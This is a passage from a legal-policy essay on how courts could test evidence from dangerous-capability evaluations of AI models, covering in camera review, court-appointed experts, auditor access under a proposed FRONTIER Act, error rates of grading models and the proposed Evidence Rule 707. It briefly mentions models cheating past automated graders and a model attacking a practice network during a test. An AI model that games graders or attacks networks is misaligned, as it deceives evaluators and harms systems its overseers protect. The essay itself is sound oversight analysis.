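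In private (*in camera*) review, a judge examines the secret material without showing it to the other side. The D.C. Circuit accepted this for classified evidence in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), in which two foreign pilots had lost their licenses because the government considered them a security risk. *Ralls* similarly gave a company the right to see only the unclassified evidence. Private review is a poor way to check a capability test, though. A judge can assess an intelligence report by reading it, but she is unlikely to notice that a program marked a partial takeover as a complete one.

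A neutral expert could fill that gap. Under Rule 706, a judge may appoint an expert whom both sides may question. In most civil cases, the parties share the cost as the judge directs. An expert with a security clearance could check the classified tasks and logs privately, then testify openly about whether the test was sound. The developer still couldn't check the tasks itself, but somebody outside the government's legal team would have.

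Judges rarely appoint experts under Rule 706, partly because the process can be slow. In 1996, a federal judge appointed four scientists to study whether silicone breast implants caused disease, and they took about two years to report. An emergency order might expire within months. Congress or the courts could choose a list of cleared experts in advance and keep declarations of their funding up to date. Otherwise, the judge would have to search a small field in which many people have worked for a developer or tested models for a government.

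The FRONTIER Act lets a developer restrict its compliance auditor more than an IVO. The developer could bar the auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the building. An auditor who later had to testify from memory would be easy to challenge on cross-examination. Restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. That rule would suit auditors too, with an added duty for the developer to keep a sealed copy of everything the assessor saw.

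The bill is also unclear about how much of the compliance audit the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send her the complete version. If the first clause controls, an official could have to decide whether to halt a model without seeing evidence already examined by a private auditor. The drafters should make clear that the second clause controls.

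### Results graded by other models

When one language model has graded another's answers, a witness can't simply report the grades as facts. The grading model may have misread the instructions, marked a confident but wrong answer as correct, or missed cheating. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin reads the existing rules as requiring testifying experts to show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable.

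The expert needs to know both how often the grader marks failures as successes and how often it marks successes as failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the grader passes 2% of the failures and misses 10% of the successes. The grader would report about 9 real successes and about 20 false ones (0.02 × 990 ≈ 20). More than two thirds of the reported successes would be false, even though the grader judged about 98% of attempts correctly.

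The mistake is easy to fix in this example because a human needs to check only 29 records. Finding missed successes takes more work. If a human checks a random 300 of the records that the grader marked as failures and finds no successes, the rate of missed successes among such records is probably below 1%, but the remaining records could still contain several. This matters if a developer claims that its model never succeeded, but not if an official needs only one proven takeover.

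The grading instructions may matter as much as the choice of grader. Developers' lawyers will ask for the instructions, and a recent order suggests that they could get them. In the Conservation Law Foundation's lawsuit against Shell, a federal magistrate judge ordered the foundation to produce the AI prompts and queries that its expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used, because they were part of her methodology. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

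Grading instructions are even more clearly part of an evaluator's method, because they define what counts as success. If they contain the correct answer to a dangerous question, a protective order could let the developer's expert see them without the most hazardous details, which a neutral expert could check instead.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI tool. Whether it applies is less certain when somebody offers the tool's output without an expert, for example through an office worker who ran the grading program and printed the results. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the hearsay rule probably doesn't help, because it relies on cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

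The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that was offered without an expert but would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee had voted 8 to 1 to publish the rule, with the Justice Department dissenting.

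The rule drew more than 70 written comments. According to Furman, most commenters who addressed the phrase "machine-generated" thought it was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, worried that the rule would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Others objected to the cost of hiring technical experts. The Justice Department said Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association countered that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

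On May 7, 2026, the committee rewrote the proposed rule. The new version would refer to artificial intelligence instead of machines and require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as unbiased validation tests. The committee did not recommend adopting this version and planned to study it further. The Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees, did the same at its meeting on June 3 and 4, so the proposal went no further that summer.

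The advisory committee heard from panels of experts in Boston on October 15. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. The meeting appears to have ended without a decision to advance the rule. By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026). Even if officials revive the project, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2029, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

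That essay examines one of the existing rules a judge could use in the meantime, Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate evidence by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. The essay's search found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under this rule, and in only two had the party offering the evidence relied on it. These opinions would give little guidance to a judge deciding whether a grading model was accurate enough.

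Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay instead, with the usual exceptions. This would stop an official from simply telling a judge that a grading model had found an attack successful. It would affect an expert less, because she could still rely on the grade under Rule 703 if other experts in her field reasonably did so.

The Boston panelists' trouble with definitions would arise in almost every capability evaluation. The revised rule defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. A language model that judges whether an answer would help a novice make a pathogen clearly qualifies. A lawyer could argue that a short program that checks whether a model captured a file also qualifies, because it makes a decision of sorts. The committee could prevent that reading by exempting programs that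 apply a fixed rule anyone can read and check.

The rule should not apply just because the model under test is an AI. If the government shows a judge the code that a model wrote to break into a practice network, the code is an object for experts to examine, like the tire Carlson examined in *Kumho Tire*. If the government offers the model's written explanation of why it attacked the network, the government is asking the judge to believe that explanation and would need evidence that such explanations are reliable.
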